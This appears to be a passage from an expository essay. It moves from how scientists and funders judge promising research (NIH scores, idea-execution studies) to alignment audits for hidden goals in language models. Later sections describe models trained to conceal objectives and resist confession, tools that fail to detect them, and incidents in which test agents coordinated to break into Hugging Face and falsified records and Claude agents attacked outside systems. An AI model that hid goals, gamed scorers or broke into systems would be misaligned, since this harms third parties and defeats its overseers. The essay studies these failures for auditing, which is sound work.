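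The researchers can get most of the benefit without knowing what the others are doing. If each chose by lottery, with a 60 per cent chance of joining the first approach, the chance of success would average 73 per cent. These figures assume that the researchers are equally able and that their chances are independent. If everyone on an approach relied on the same faulty instrument, they would tend to fail together, and adding people would help less than the formula implies.

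The approaches a community should pursue can therefore differ from those any one member should pursue. In the example, the community should pursue both approaches, but each member can work on only one. Each member's choice should depend on their own skills and on what the others are working on. Under the rules of Marina DiMarco and Kareem Khalifa, whose account Fischer discusses, only scientists with a suitable capability have to pursue a question. Fischer prefers to treat a missing capability as a cost, because people can acquire new skills. If nobody yet has the skills for a project, the community still has to decide whether to train someone.

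Researchers' goals can also differ. Šešelja and colleagues hold that a claim about what someone should pursue has force only if it appeals to that person's goals. A researcher who cares whether the community solves the problem has a reason to leave a crowded approach, but one who cares only about credit has no reason to leave when researchers are split eight and two, even though the community would do better if someone moved.

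### Units, surprises and disputed values

Because gain and cost usually come in different units, the difference between them depends on the exchange rate between those units. The projects with gains of 10 and 4 and costs of 8 and 2 tied only because one unit of gain was worth exactly one unit of cost. If a unit of gain is worth 2 units of cost, the larger project has a net gain of 12 and the smaller one 6. If it is worth 0.7, the larger project loses 1 and the smaller one gains 0.8. The ratio of gain to cost ranks the smaller project first at any exchange rate.

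The formula also requires a complete list of outcomes. Penzias and Wilson did not expect their antenna to pick up leftover heat from the Big Bang, and Wilhelm Röntgen did not plan to discover X-rays. Leaving out surprises can change a ranking. If two projects cost the same and have listed gains of 10 and 8, an extra 1 per cent chance of an unlisted discovery worth more than 200 would put the second ahead. Planners cannot estimate such a chance directly, but they can allow for it by preferring broadly sensitive instruments. Some gains do not come from any particular result. Fischer reports an objection by Vijay and Arrabito that the model misses projects such as genome databases, whose value may appear only years later, when other researchers use them for purposes nobody foresaw.

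Probability and value are also hard to separate, although they are distinct terms in the formula. A surprising result is often valuable because it was surprising, and excluding something that nobody expected is usually worth little. A scientist who lowers the estimated probability of a discovery may therefore have to raise its estimated value, so the expected gain falls by less than the probability does.

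The value of a result can also change after the experiment. The discovery of the Higgs boson was a triumph for experimenters, but it disappointed many theorists, who had hoped for a result that pointed beyond the Standard Model. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, and physicists later valued their result for its connection with Einstein's special relativity. Occasionally research changes the standards by which results are valued. Galileo's telescope observations had little value by the standards of Aristotelian physics, but they helped to overthrow it, and they had great value by the standards of the physics that replaced it. Someone deciding whether to look through the telescope could not have known which standards to use.

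Even at the time of the decision, scientists may disagree about what a result is worth, and a no-lose theorem does not resolve that disagreement. In the early 1990s, many solid-state physicists, who study materials, opposed the Superconducting Super Collider in Texas because they thought their own field needed the money more. They could have accepted every probability the particle physicists gave and still opposed it. Whether such a disagreement changes the decision depends on the cost of the work. In the ulcer example, a scientist who valued correctly accepting the bacterial theory at 100 would calculate an expected value of 11.7, while one who valued it at 50 would calculate 7.2. Both would support the work if it cost the equivalent of 5, but only the first would if it cost 10.

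## Whether promise can be judged before the test

Calculating a project's expected gain requires estimating the probability of each result before the work starts. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend, who denied that science follows any fixed method, thought it was a mistake to demand such forecasts of a new idea. In a passage that Fischer quotes, he compared the demand to "putting the cart before the horse", because critics want a guarantee before they will allow the research, and only the research could supply it. In his view, scientists who take up a new idea have only hope to go on, and those who reject it are acting on superstition.

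Taken literally, this objection is about guarantees, but people can usually choose sensibly without them. The householder with the damp ceiling needed only rough probabilities, which she could estimate from what had gone wrong in similar houses.

A scientist with a radically new theory may have no similar cases to consult. *What Should We Do in Science?* reports an objection from the philosopher Jamie Shaw, following Feyerabend, that any standard for judging an idea in advance comes from current knowledge, which the research itself may overturn. Galileo's telescope observations, for example, helped to overturn Aristotelian physics. On this view, we can tell only in retrospect which research was worth doing. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre makes a related argument that nobody can predict the invention of a radically new concept, because anyone able to state the prediction would already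 have the concept.

These arguments concern what research will find, but people can often estimate whether it will settle a question without knowing the answer. *What Should We Do in Science?* gives the example of fusion power. Nobody knows whether it will ever be commercially useful, but engineers have good reason to expect their experiments to settle the question. Physicists were in a similar position with the Higgs boson. The arguments also assume that research will change scientific standards radically, which may be true of Galileo's work but not of most projects.

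Virmajoki (2023), in *Pursuitworthiness in the scheme of futures*, proposes mapping the possible futures of science instead of predicting which will happen. Some philosophers want scientists to keep developing alternative theories in case an accepted theory collapses. The money this takes is wasted unless such a crisis comes. The map would show which futures each policy prepares for. Virmajoki leaves aside how likely those futures are, which a funder who can afford to prepare for only one still needs to know.

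### The equivalence principle

In 2022 Shaw drew a stronger conclusion, which he called the equivalence principle: "We can treat all research proposals as equally viable forerunners of success". If the principle is right, there is no good reason to prefer one proposal to another, and the choice between them is a matter of taste.

Shaw applies the principle only to what he calls luxury science, meaning research with no deadline set by practical or moral needs. His example is testing for Hawking radiation, which black holes are thought to emit. He exempts urgent science, such as developing a vaccine during a pandemic. In support, he cites studies that compare reviewers' scores with later success, and argues that reviewers can predict success to some degree within about five years, but not over longer periods.

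Fischer replies that basic research has deadlines too. If a project will produce nothing for decades, researchers who need results for their careers may abandon it, and its results are then lost rather than delayed. Particle physicists worry that if no new machine follows the Large Hadron Collider, young physicists will have no experiment to train on, and the field will lose skills it needs for later discoveries.

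This reply shows that funders of basic research need a way to choose, but not that they have one. A better objection is that Shaw's principle divides research by whether it has a deadline, but his evidence divides it by how soon results come. These have little to do with each other, since a laboratory may finish a basic physics experiment in two years, while an urgently needed vaccine may take twenty. Fischer suggests that applied research is easier to predict because it answers a well-defined need, so researchers can plan it in steps and check each one.

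Even if all proposals were equally likely to succeed, the choice would not be a matter of taste, because they would still differ in cost.

### What grant reviewers can foresee

If the equivalence principle held without exception, reviewers' scores would be unrelated to what projects later achieve. The largest body of evidence on this comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund medical research. Committees of scientists score the applications, and each receives a percentile, where 0 is best. The institutes then generally fund applications in order of score until the money runs out.

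In 2015 the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha published a study of 137,215 research grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. They counted the papers that acknowledged each grant within five years, the citations to those papers up to 2013, and the patents that followed. They compared grants that the same committee had scored in the same year, and adjusted for each applicant's publications, earlier grants, training and institution. Grants with scores about ten points worse produced 7 per cent fewer papers, 15 per cent fewer citations and 14 per cent fewer patents. Reviewers apparently learned something from the proposals that they could not have learned from the applicants' records. Since Li and Agha counted only papers from the first five years, their result does not contradict Shaw's claim about the longer term.

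Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom fund anything worse. Among these, the score accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in citations. When one grant is picked at random from the more cited half and one from the less cited half, the more cited grant has the better score only 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of 0, 334 produced no citations at all. They also cite two smaller studies, one of just over 400 renewed grants and one of 1,492 grants, that found no correlation between scores and output.

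The two analyses conflict less than they seem to, because one emphasises averages and the other individual grants. In the reanalysis, each one-point drop in score goes with 9.6 more citations on average, so grants that scored 5 should receive about 96 more citations than grants that scored 15. But the citation counts of individual grants vary around these averages with a standard deviation of about 600. The scores are therefore nearly useless for deciding between two good applications, but a funder who makes thousands of such decisions can still gain from using them.

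Something other than good judgement may explain part of the 96. Fang and colleagues note that scientists cite more papers than they used to, and that recent grants tend to have better scores because competition has increased. Li and Agha avoided this problem by comparing grants from the same year, and still found a difference.

Both analyses suggest that reviewers are best at recognising exceptional proposals. In the reanalysis, grants with scores of 2 or better received significantly more citations than the rest, but among grants with scores from 3 to 20, scores were barely related to citations. Li and Agha looked at papers among the most cited 0.1 per cent of their year. They estimated that a grant with a score near 0 would produce 0.05 more of these papers, about the average number per grant, than one with a score near 10. Between scores of 20 and 30, the estimated difference was only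 0.0004.

### The missing rejected projects

Both analyses cover only funded projects. Li and Agha had a good reason for this, since a rejected project may achieve little simply because nobody paid for it, and its failure would not show that the reviewers were right. But neither analysis can therefore show how many excellent projects the committees turned down.

Leaving out the rejected applications also makes the scores look less informative than they are, because the remaining scores cover a narrower range. Similarly, height predicts who becomes a professional basketball player better than it predicts who is best among the professionals, nearly all of whom are tall. If scores and later output both followed bell curves and had a correlation of 0.3 across all applications (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), the correlation among the best-scored fifth would be only about 0.15. The reanalysis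 found about 0.09 for citations, so reviewers may be noticeably better at judging the full range of applications than at ranking the best ones.

Grants funded despite poor scores could distort the results further. According to US Government Accountability Office figures cited by Fang and colleagues, 13 per cent of these grants in 2003–2007 had scores below the usual standard for funding. If officials chose these exceptions well, the poorly scored grants in the data are better than most poorly scored applications. Li and Agha found a sign of this among the roughly 1 per cent of grants with scores worse than 50, where worse scores went with more citations.

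Fang and colleagues say there is general agreement that reviewers can tell sound applications from seriously flawed ones. This is plausible, and it is the judgement people trust most, but neither analysis tested it. The NIH data cannot confirm it because most of the seriously flawed applications were never funded.

Citations are also an imperfect measure of success, because scientists cite papers that are useful, fashionable, or interesting but wrong. For example, an influential 1954 study of stomach bacteria helped steer researchers away from the cause of many ulcers. A committee that predicted the study's influence would have scored well on this measure without helping anyone find that cause.

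Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could save time by picking out the best 20 per cent of applications and letting a lottery, or the funder's priorities, decide among them. *Research Funding* argues for such a lottery, and New Zealand's Health Research Council already uses one for its Explorer Grants. A lottery would ignore any differences in promise that reviewers can detect within the top group. If half the eligible applications had scored 5 and half 15, funding only the better half would yield about 48 more citations per grant than choosing at random, and probably fewer once the year of the grant is accounted for. Whether that gain justifies the reviewers' time depends on how much time they spend, which neither analysis measured.

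### Ideas before and after someone carries them out

A rejected idea gets a fairer test if researchers carry out ideas regardless of how reviewers rated them. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) came close to this with 43 ideas for research on language models, the AI systems that produce text. Human experts wrote 19 of the ideas, and an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, produced the other 24. Reviewers had already rated all of them in an earlier study.

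Each of 43 researchers chose preferred topics and received a random idea from those topics, without knowing whether it came from a person or a machine. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each carrying out their ideas and wrote short papers on the results. They could change details of the experiments, but not the central method. Then 58 expert reviewers, who also did not know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects.

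| Average rating out of ten | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Reviewers rated the AI system's ideas above the human ideas on every measure before anyone had carried them out, and below them on every measure afterwards. With so few projects, the final difference could be due to chance, but that is a much less likely explanation for why the AI ideas' ratings fell further than the human ideas' ratings.

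Reviewers had often rated the ideas as if they would work. One reviewer said that a project would be worth publishing if the experiments succeeded, but that this was hard to predict. Reviewers of the finished projects could see when a method did not beat a simple alternative or took too much computing power. One AI idea had impressed reviewers with a plan to recruit native speakers of several languages as judges. The researcher who carried it out used a language model instead, and a later reviewer called this a weakness. To save time and money, researchers dropped human judges from six of the 24 AI ideas and from none of the human ideas. But the gap remains without those six, so impractical plans explain only a small part of it.

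The ratings of the human ideas hardly moved on average, except for the overall score. This doesn't show that reviewers can judge human ideas well in advance, because individual ratings can rise and fall without changing the average. Si and colleagues found that ratings before and after the test correlated only weakly in most cases. The correlation was even negative for the AI ideas' excitement ratings. Some of this mismatch is probably noise, since reviewers disagree even about finished papers and each project had only four or five reviewers.

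The experiment covers one narrow kind of research, new ways of wording instructions to language models, which researchers can test in three months. Another 23 researchers signed up but did not finish, mostly for personal reasons. A newer AI model might well propose better ideas, but that would not make people better at judging them in advance. The final ratings are still opinions, though the reviewers gave them after seeing experimental results.

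### Language models that predict the winner

Researchers have also tried to get forecasts from language models, which are trained on far more papers than any reviewer has read. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen and colleagues gave models descriptions of two ideas with the same goal and asked which would score better on a set of benchmarks, or standard tests. For example, they might ask which of two methods of getting round an AI system's safeguards would succeed more often. Models such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used as released, did no better than guessing, even with a tool for finding relevant papers. Wen and colleagues took this to mean that a model needs special preparation to make such forecasts.

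*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes how to train much smaller models, with 8 billion parameters each, to predict which idea in a new pair scored higher on a benchmark. The training pairs come from public leaderboards, which rank methods by their benchmark scores.

Leaderboards have a gap similar to the one in the NIH data, because researchers seldom publish a method that fails completely. The pairs mostly contain ideas that worked well enough to report, so a model trained on them may learn to tell a good method from a slightly better one without learning to recognise a hopeless one. The papers that report the results may also be in the model's training data, in which case it is recalling the results rather than predicting them. Wen and colleagues therefore also tested their system on unpublished projects.

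An idea can win on a benchmark without being true or even worth the effort. A method can win because it suits the quirks of one test, even if nobody understands why it works. The better of two ideas may also require ten times the resources, or both may be a waste of time.

A model that reviews research may also have its own biases. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites earlier findings that reviews written by language models focus too much on technical validity and cover novelty less than expert reviews do. Such a reviewer might have judged Wegener's theory of continental drift harshly for its obvious technical fault, even though its central idea was very good.

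### Criticising bad choices

Reviewers who cannot reliably rank good projects may still be able to say what is wrong with a bad one. DiMarco and Khalifa (2021) start from this kind of criticism in *Sins of Inquiry*, treating research as a practice of asking and answering questions, with norms that researchers can break.

Some of these norms are obligations. If a question has a certain important feature, some of the scientists able to pursue it should do so. During a pandemic, for example, people could criticise vaccine researchers if none worked on a vaccine. Other norms are prohibitions. If a question has a certain defect, nobody should pursue it, as when an experiment would make animals suffer for no good reason. Any of these norms can give way to a more important one. Virmajoki quotes DiMarco and Khalifa's point that politicians, activists and other people outside science can use criticism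 based on these norms to hold scientists accountable.

A critic can often judge a plan without predicting its results. Reviewers in Si and colleagues' experiment complained that some finished projects lacked a comparison with established methods or used a different measure from earlier work. A careful reader could have looked for these faults in the original plans, but the reviewers who saw the plans rarely commented on details of the experiments. Asking reviewers specific questions about a plan might therefore work better than asking how exciting it is, though the experiment did not test this.

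Fischer doubts that norms can guide most decisions. If norms cover only extreme cases, they leave nearly everything open, since a scientist who ought to help fight a pandemic could still work on many different questions. If they are more specific, they will conflict, as when the only way to develop a vaccine harms animals. Someone then has to weigh the benefits against the harm, which is the kind of judgement the norms were supposed to replace. Criticism can rule out some projects, but it cannot rank the rest.

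### How much weight a forecast deserves

Even a weak forecast is worth having if it takes less time than it saves. Suppose exactly one of two ideas will work, and each takes 103 hours to carry out. A researcher who tosses a coin to choose where to start will carry out 1.5 ideas on average to find the one that works. With advice that is right 60 per cent of the time, the average falls to 1.4, which saves about ten hours. That would justify an hour's reading by a colleague, but a committee that took a week would use more time than it saved.

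A clear difference in cost should also outweigh a weak forecast. The NIH told reviewers to ignore budgets, and its institutes then funded applications mostly in order of score. Li and Agha estimate that a project with a score ten points worse will receive 15 per cent fewer citations on average. If it also costs 20 per cent less, it should produce about 6 per cent more citations per dollar, so a funder who wanted citations should prefer it.

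The evidence supports sorting proposals roughly, especially to pick out a few exceptional ones, and forecasting what ordinary projects will produce within a few years. It does not support fine rankings of good proposals or confident ratings of ideas that nobody has begun to carry out. It also has little bearing on radically new theories, the case that worried Feyerabend.

None of these studies asked people how probable a hypothesis was and then checked whether it was true. They give some indirect support to Peirce's distrust of likelihood, since experts' expectations poorly predicted the success of individual projects. But someone who tests many similar hypotheses can check directly whether their own estimates are reliable, by writing down a probability before each test and comparing it with the result. If about seven in ten of the hypotheses they rated at 70 per cent turn out to be true,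 their next such rating should count in deciding which hypothesis to pursue.

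## What it takes to test a hypothesis about an AI model's goals

An alignment audit is a systematic investigation of whether an AI model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Auditors have the same problem as Peirce's physicist, since a model's behaviour has many possible explanations and each takes time and money to test. But they have an unusual advantage, because researchers can deliberately train a goal into a model, ask other people to find it, and count how often they succeed.

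### Explaining a compliment

Suppose a language model tells a user that her mediocre poem is wonderful. The model may be trying to please her. It may also have learned to pursue high scores. Developers often train language models by scoring their answers with an automated grader and making high-scoring answers more likely, and the grader may have given high scores to flattery. Pleasing users and scoring well are both candidate goals, meaning possible goals that fit the model's behaviour so far. The flattery could also be a habit that serves no goal.

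Another thousand compliments would not help the auditor, because all three explanations predict them. She has to work out where the predictions differ.

| Situation | Model wants to please the user | Model wants a high score | Model flatters out of habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| User likes praise, grader rewards it | Flatters | Flatters | Flatters |
| User likes praise, grader penalises it | Flatters | Does not flatter | Flatters |
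| User dislikes praise, grader rewards it | Does not flatter | Flatters | Flatters |

Real models behave less consistently than this table implies, but a few answers in a well-chosen situation can still give strong evidence about a model's goal. Suppose the grader penalises praise, and a model whose goal is to please the user would flatter her 90 per cent of the time, while one whose goal is a high score would do so 20 per cent of the time. If the auditor starts with even odds between these two goals, one flattering answer raises the probability that the model's goal is to please the user to 82 per cent, and three independent ones raise it to 99 per cent.

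The test also depends on the model believing what the auditor tells it about the grader. A model that wants a high score might keep flattering because it does not believe that this grader penalises praise. This is Duhem's problem again, since a false background assumption can make a prediction fail.

### Four teams and one hidden goal

For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue high scores from graders and challenged four teams to discover this objective. They first trained the model on invented documents about mistakes that graders supposedly make, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of these mistakes. The model also began to exploit mistakes that it had encountered only in the documents, which a mere habit of adding chocolate would not explain. Sheshadri, Ewart and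 colleagues note in *AuditBench* (2026) that Marks and colleagues also trained the model to conceal its objective.

The teams did not know what the objective was. Three of them could inspect the model's training data and its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. They found the objective by prompting the model to behave in revealing ways, searching the training data and examining the model's internal activity. The fourth team could only talk to the model, and did not find the objective.

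This suggests that access matters a lot, but only one team had restricted access, and it might have failed even with full access. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a second game, also from 2025, in which auditors without access to the models' internals could not identify the ones that deliberately underperformed on tests. Such games are hard to repeat because people who have learned the answer cannot play again.

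### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Researchers need many games to estimate a detection rate, the probability that a test reveals a goal if the model has it. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore trained 56 target models and replaced the human teams with an automated investigator, a language model that can question the target and use tools. Each target has one of 14 hidden behaviours. One target flatters every user, another gives only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic, and a third subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.

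The researchers trained each behaviour into four versions of the same model. Two versions learned it from 3,000 sample conversations that displayed it, and two from 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained every version not to confess to the behaviour. One version of each pair learned only to imitate evasive answers, while the other also learned from examples of confessions to avoid.

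In each run, the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and then made ten guesses about the target's hidden behaviour. The run succeeded if any guess matched that behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the investigator 16 times on each target with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 runs.

Some of the tools let the investigator write the first words of the target's answer, make the target write the user's next message, or have it continue text outside any conversation. In the enhanced version of each of these tools, a helper model writes many varied prompts and returns all the results. The investigator can also read transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program, or use tools that read or alter the target's internal activity.

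| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing a text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Starting the target's answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Steering the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

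These rates are generous for two reasons. An auditor given ten guesses may have to test all ten, even when one of them is right. Naming a behaviour is also easier than explaining it. An investigator that reported "flatters users" would have succeeded, but an auditor would still not know whether the model's goal is to please users or to score well.

Success also depended heavily on how the target had been trained. Averaged over the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest targets, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. It succeeded in 22.2 per cent of runs on the hardest targets, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. No tool raised the success rate on the hardest targets by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve lowered it. Tools that examined or altered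 internal activity raised the average rate on the easiest targets from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent, but slightly reduced success on all the targets with the stronger training.

### Why a good tool may not help

Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced useful evidence when tested alone but did not help the investigator reach the right answer. One reason is that the investigator often ignored them. In two thirds of the runs where it could have the target continue a text, it never did so. The helper model improved results largely by doing this work for the investigator.

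Tools can also distract an investigator. After reading Petri's summaries, the investigator questioned the target only about a third as often as usual, and in half of these runs it pursued ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that it would rarely have raised otherwise. Steering targets towards honesty often made them admit to faults they did not have, so the investigator followed false leads.

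The investigator also had trouble turning evidence into a hypothesis. One target cheated on programming problems by writing code that worked only for the expected tests. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can label, picked out a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator responded with generic questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that the hard part is thinking of the right hypothesis, a step Peirce called abduction, since checking one against the evidence is easy.

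When the evidence did suggest a hypothesis, the investigator could test it quickly. The target that praised Anthropic's researchers rarely revealed this bias in ordinary conversation. But when the investigator made it write the user's side, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the target treated people from different companies, and found the bias in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the target and 14 of 16 on another.

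Repeating an audit with the same tool may therefore be a poor use of money. In ordinary conversation, the investigator identified targets that withheld information to protect animals in 60 of 64 runs, but targets that deferred to users' mistakes in only 17 of 64. With Petri's transcripts, the investigator identified the first kind in 37 runs and the second in 41. If runs were independent and had these success rates, two ordinary runs would identify a deferential target 46 per cent of the time, while one ordinary run and one with Petri would do so 74 per cent of the time. Replacing the second ordinary run with Petri would reduce the chance of identifying an animal-protecting target only from 99.6 to 97.4 per cent.

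Human auditors also need help. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 71 human auditors tried to make an AI system fail in specified ways, with and without an AI assistant. On average, 4.0 per cent of their attempts succeeded without the assistant and 14.2 per cent with it. But 35 of the 71 never succeeded either way, so the average is a poor guide to how any one auditor will do. The auditors were also trying to provoke known kinds of failure, which is a different task from inferring an unknown goal.

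### Producing candidates and narrowing them down

If thinking of the right hypothesis is the hard part, auditors need methods that supply candidates as well as methods that choose between them. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, start from a given list of features and estimate how much weight a model places on each. With two features, the probability that a model prefers answer A to answer B is

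P = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂))

Here d₁ could be how much more A pleases the user than B does, and d₂ how much more it pleases the grader. The auditor wants to know the weights w₁ and w₂. If A beats B by 1 on both features, a model that gives weight only to pleasing the user (weights 2 and 0), one that gives weight only to pleasing the grader (0 and 2) and one that weights both equally (1 and 1) will all choose A 88 per cent of the time. To tell them apart, the auditor needs a pair in which A pleases the user more but the grader less. If each difference is 1, the three models will choose A 88, 12 and 50 per cent of the time, respectively.

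Bou and colleagues keep a range of possible weights, rather than a single set, and update it as answers arrive. They compared answers from small language models before and after training to avoid toxic language, and the range narrowed over five rounds of data. They then used the inferred weights to retrain the original models. A model retrained with the first round's estimate learned to avoid toxic words by repeating itself or breaking off mid-sentence. With later estimates, toxicity fell about as much as it did in a model trained with the true grader.

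However, a narrowing range does not prove that the data have separated the candidates. Bou and colleagues approximate the uncertainty about each weight separately. If two features always varied together, this approximation could give a narrow range for both weights even though the data had determined only their sum. The method also leaves out any goal that its features do not represent.

Asking the model is quicker, but a model with a hidden goal may lie. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tried to make GPT-4.1 more truthful by training it on 770 short exchanges about school subjects. In half of them, the model gave a wrong answer and then admitted it when asked. The researchers then gave the model instructions, such as to book only American Airlines flights even if those cost far more, and told it to keep the instructions confidential.

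The training carried over surprisingly well. When questioned, the retrained model nearly always admitted to having a hidden objective, and it confessed falsely at most 1 per cent of the time. Without the retraining, the model never admitted to one. The retrained model also revealed between 28 and 100 per cent of the details of its instructions, depending on the task. But Li and colleagues had put the objectives in the model's written instructions, where it could read them. A model that acquires a goal through training may have no such text, and may be unable to describe the goal even if it is honest.

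Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, look for candidates in the training process. Their program, Obj-Disco, examines copies of a model saved at different points in its training, along with the grader's scores. A language model describes a trend in the answers, such as increasing length, and the program calculates how much of the scoring this trend explains. The language model then describes another trend, based on the answers explained worst so far. In several experiments, models trained on the resulting lists of objectives achieved more than 90 per cent of the score of models trained with the original grader.

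In one experiment, the grader was supposed to reward helpfulness but also made the model more willing to discuss illegal acts. Obj-Disco listed a misaligned objective in 20 of 34 trials, so a single trial would often miss the problem. A version that could choose only from 15 objectives written in advance did so in 15 trials, and a language model asked to list objectives in a single step never did. Auditors also need the saved copies and the grader's scores, which outsiders seldom have.

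The auditor of the flattering model could use Obj-Disco to find out that the grader had rewarded flattery. She would then have good reason to suspect that the model wants high scores, but the same rewards could also teach a model to please users. To distinguish the two goals, she could question the model after the kind of training that Li and colleagues used, or compare pairs of answers in which the goals conflict. A confession would be weaker evidence than a consistent pattern of choices, because the model might have learned to confess what its questioners expect.

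### Why OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the test, each agent had to exploit a specified weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. The agents might have wanted to steal the answers to the test, or to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

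METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that understanding the scorer seemed to be the main motive. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

The order of events is strong evidence against the hypothesis that the main attack was meant to steal flags. Agents on the board had worked out how to generate the flag for any task by 9 July, two days before the attack. But they believed that the scorer would read a record of their actions and disqualify anyone who had not used the specified weakness, so they still had a reason to study the scorer after they no longer needed to steal flags. OpenAI actually ran no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags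 they had. Their interest in Hugging Face also declined when the search turned up nothing useful about the scorer, although many agents had stopped running by then.

Some of the evidence fits either motive. The search for Hugging Face passwords began after one agent noticed a restricted collection of another model's attempts at similar problems. These records might have shown how a scorer worked, but they might also have contained solutions to copy. METR gave less weight to the search for legitimate solutions partly because many agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, but that reason does not apply to agents with solvable tasks. Many agents also joined because they were generally inclined to help their peers, so a single motive may not explain all 700.

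Three investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, returning twice as OpenAI supplied more data. They ended up with more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. They used about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per record.

METR could not read all the records itself, so it relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record they were reading. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR could not rule out that its own agents had lied. At least 7 per cent of the records contained actions that agents had deliberately falsified, though the examples METR found were small and obvious tests.

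METR's investigators could not question the model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had cut off access to it. With access, they could have distinguished between the possible motives directly by giving new copies of the model a choice between a file of solutions and a description of the scorer. Instead, they had to infer motives from what the agents had happened to do and write.

Outside investigators still have to negotiate for this kind of access. METR wants them to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The Standard's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI model hacking incident during testing* reports that Anthropic promised METR broad access to records and employees for a later inquiry into break-ins by Anthropic's own models. Reviewing what a developer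 has written requires much less access. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from Anthropic's report, so they could criticise its reasoning but not test a rival explanation of a model's behaviour.

### Searching millions of records

Auditors often have to find suspicious behaviour before they can ask what caused it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company first searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The search had missed a set of records, and a fourth case turned up there in August.

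Anthropic then searched about 481 million records in two stages. A first scan looked for simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million records that the scan flagged, which limited the expensive test to about 2 per cent of the total. The search found the four known cases again and no others as serious. This is encouraging, but a search that caught only half of such cases would still have a one in sixteen chance of finding all four.

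In the fourth case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a stranger's machine during an exercise. It might have known that the machine belonged to an outsider, or believed that it was part of the exercise. Anthropic examined the model's written reasoning and questioned the model afterwards. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*, the model considered in only 1 per cent of its reasoning passages that the target might be an unrelated third party. When questioned, it said 79 per cent of the time that the machine had been built for the exercise, and the rest of the time that it was a real machine included in the exercise.

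Both methods support the explanation that the model was mistaken, but they are not independent, since each relies on what the model writes about itself. The mistake does not fully excuse the model, because it had briefly considered the right answer and carried on anyway. Across the four cases, Anthropic identified biased reasoning about whether the targets were real and a reckless willingness to cause harm to finish a task.

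### Planted goals and natural ones

Nearly all measured detection rates come from models in which researchers planted something to find. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such models may be easier to audit, because narrow training changes a small, recognisable part of a model's internal activity, while a goal that develops in ordinary training may be spread more widely.

Some of their best tools may work by recovering traces of the training that planted the goal. Having the target model continue a text worked best on targets trained on documents, succeeding 86.6 per cent of the time when the training against confession was weaker and 82.6 per cent when it was stronger. A model trained on 40,000 documents about its own behaviour may just write another one. A model that acquired a goal because a grader happened to reward it would have no such documents to reproduce.

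Planting can also make an audit harder. Sheshadri and colleagues trained every target to resist confessing, but a model that picked up flattery by accident might admit it at once. The rates they report are therefore a better guide to which tools work on which kinds of training than to the chance of finding an unintended goal in a new model.

### Models that recognise a test

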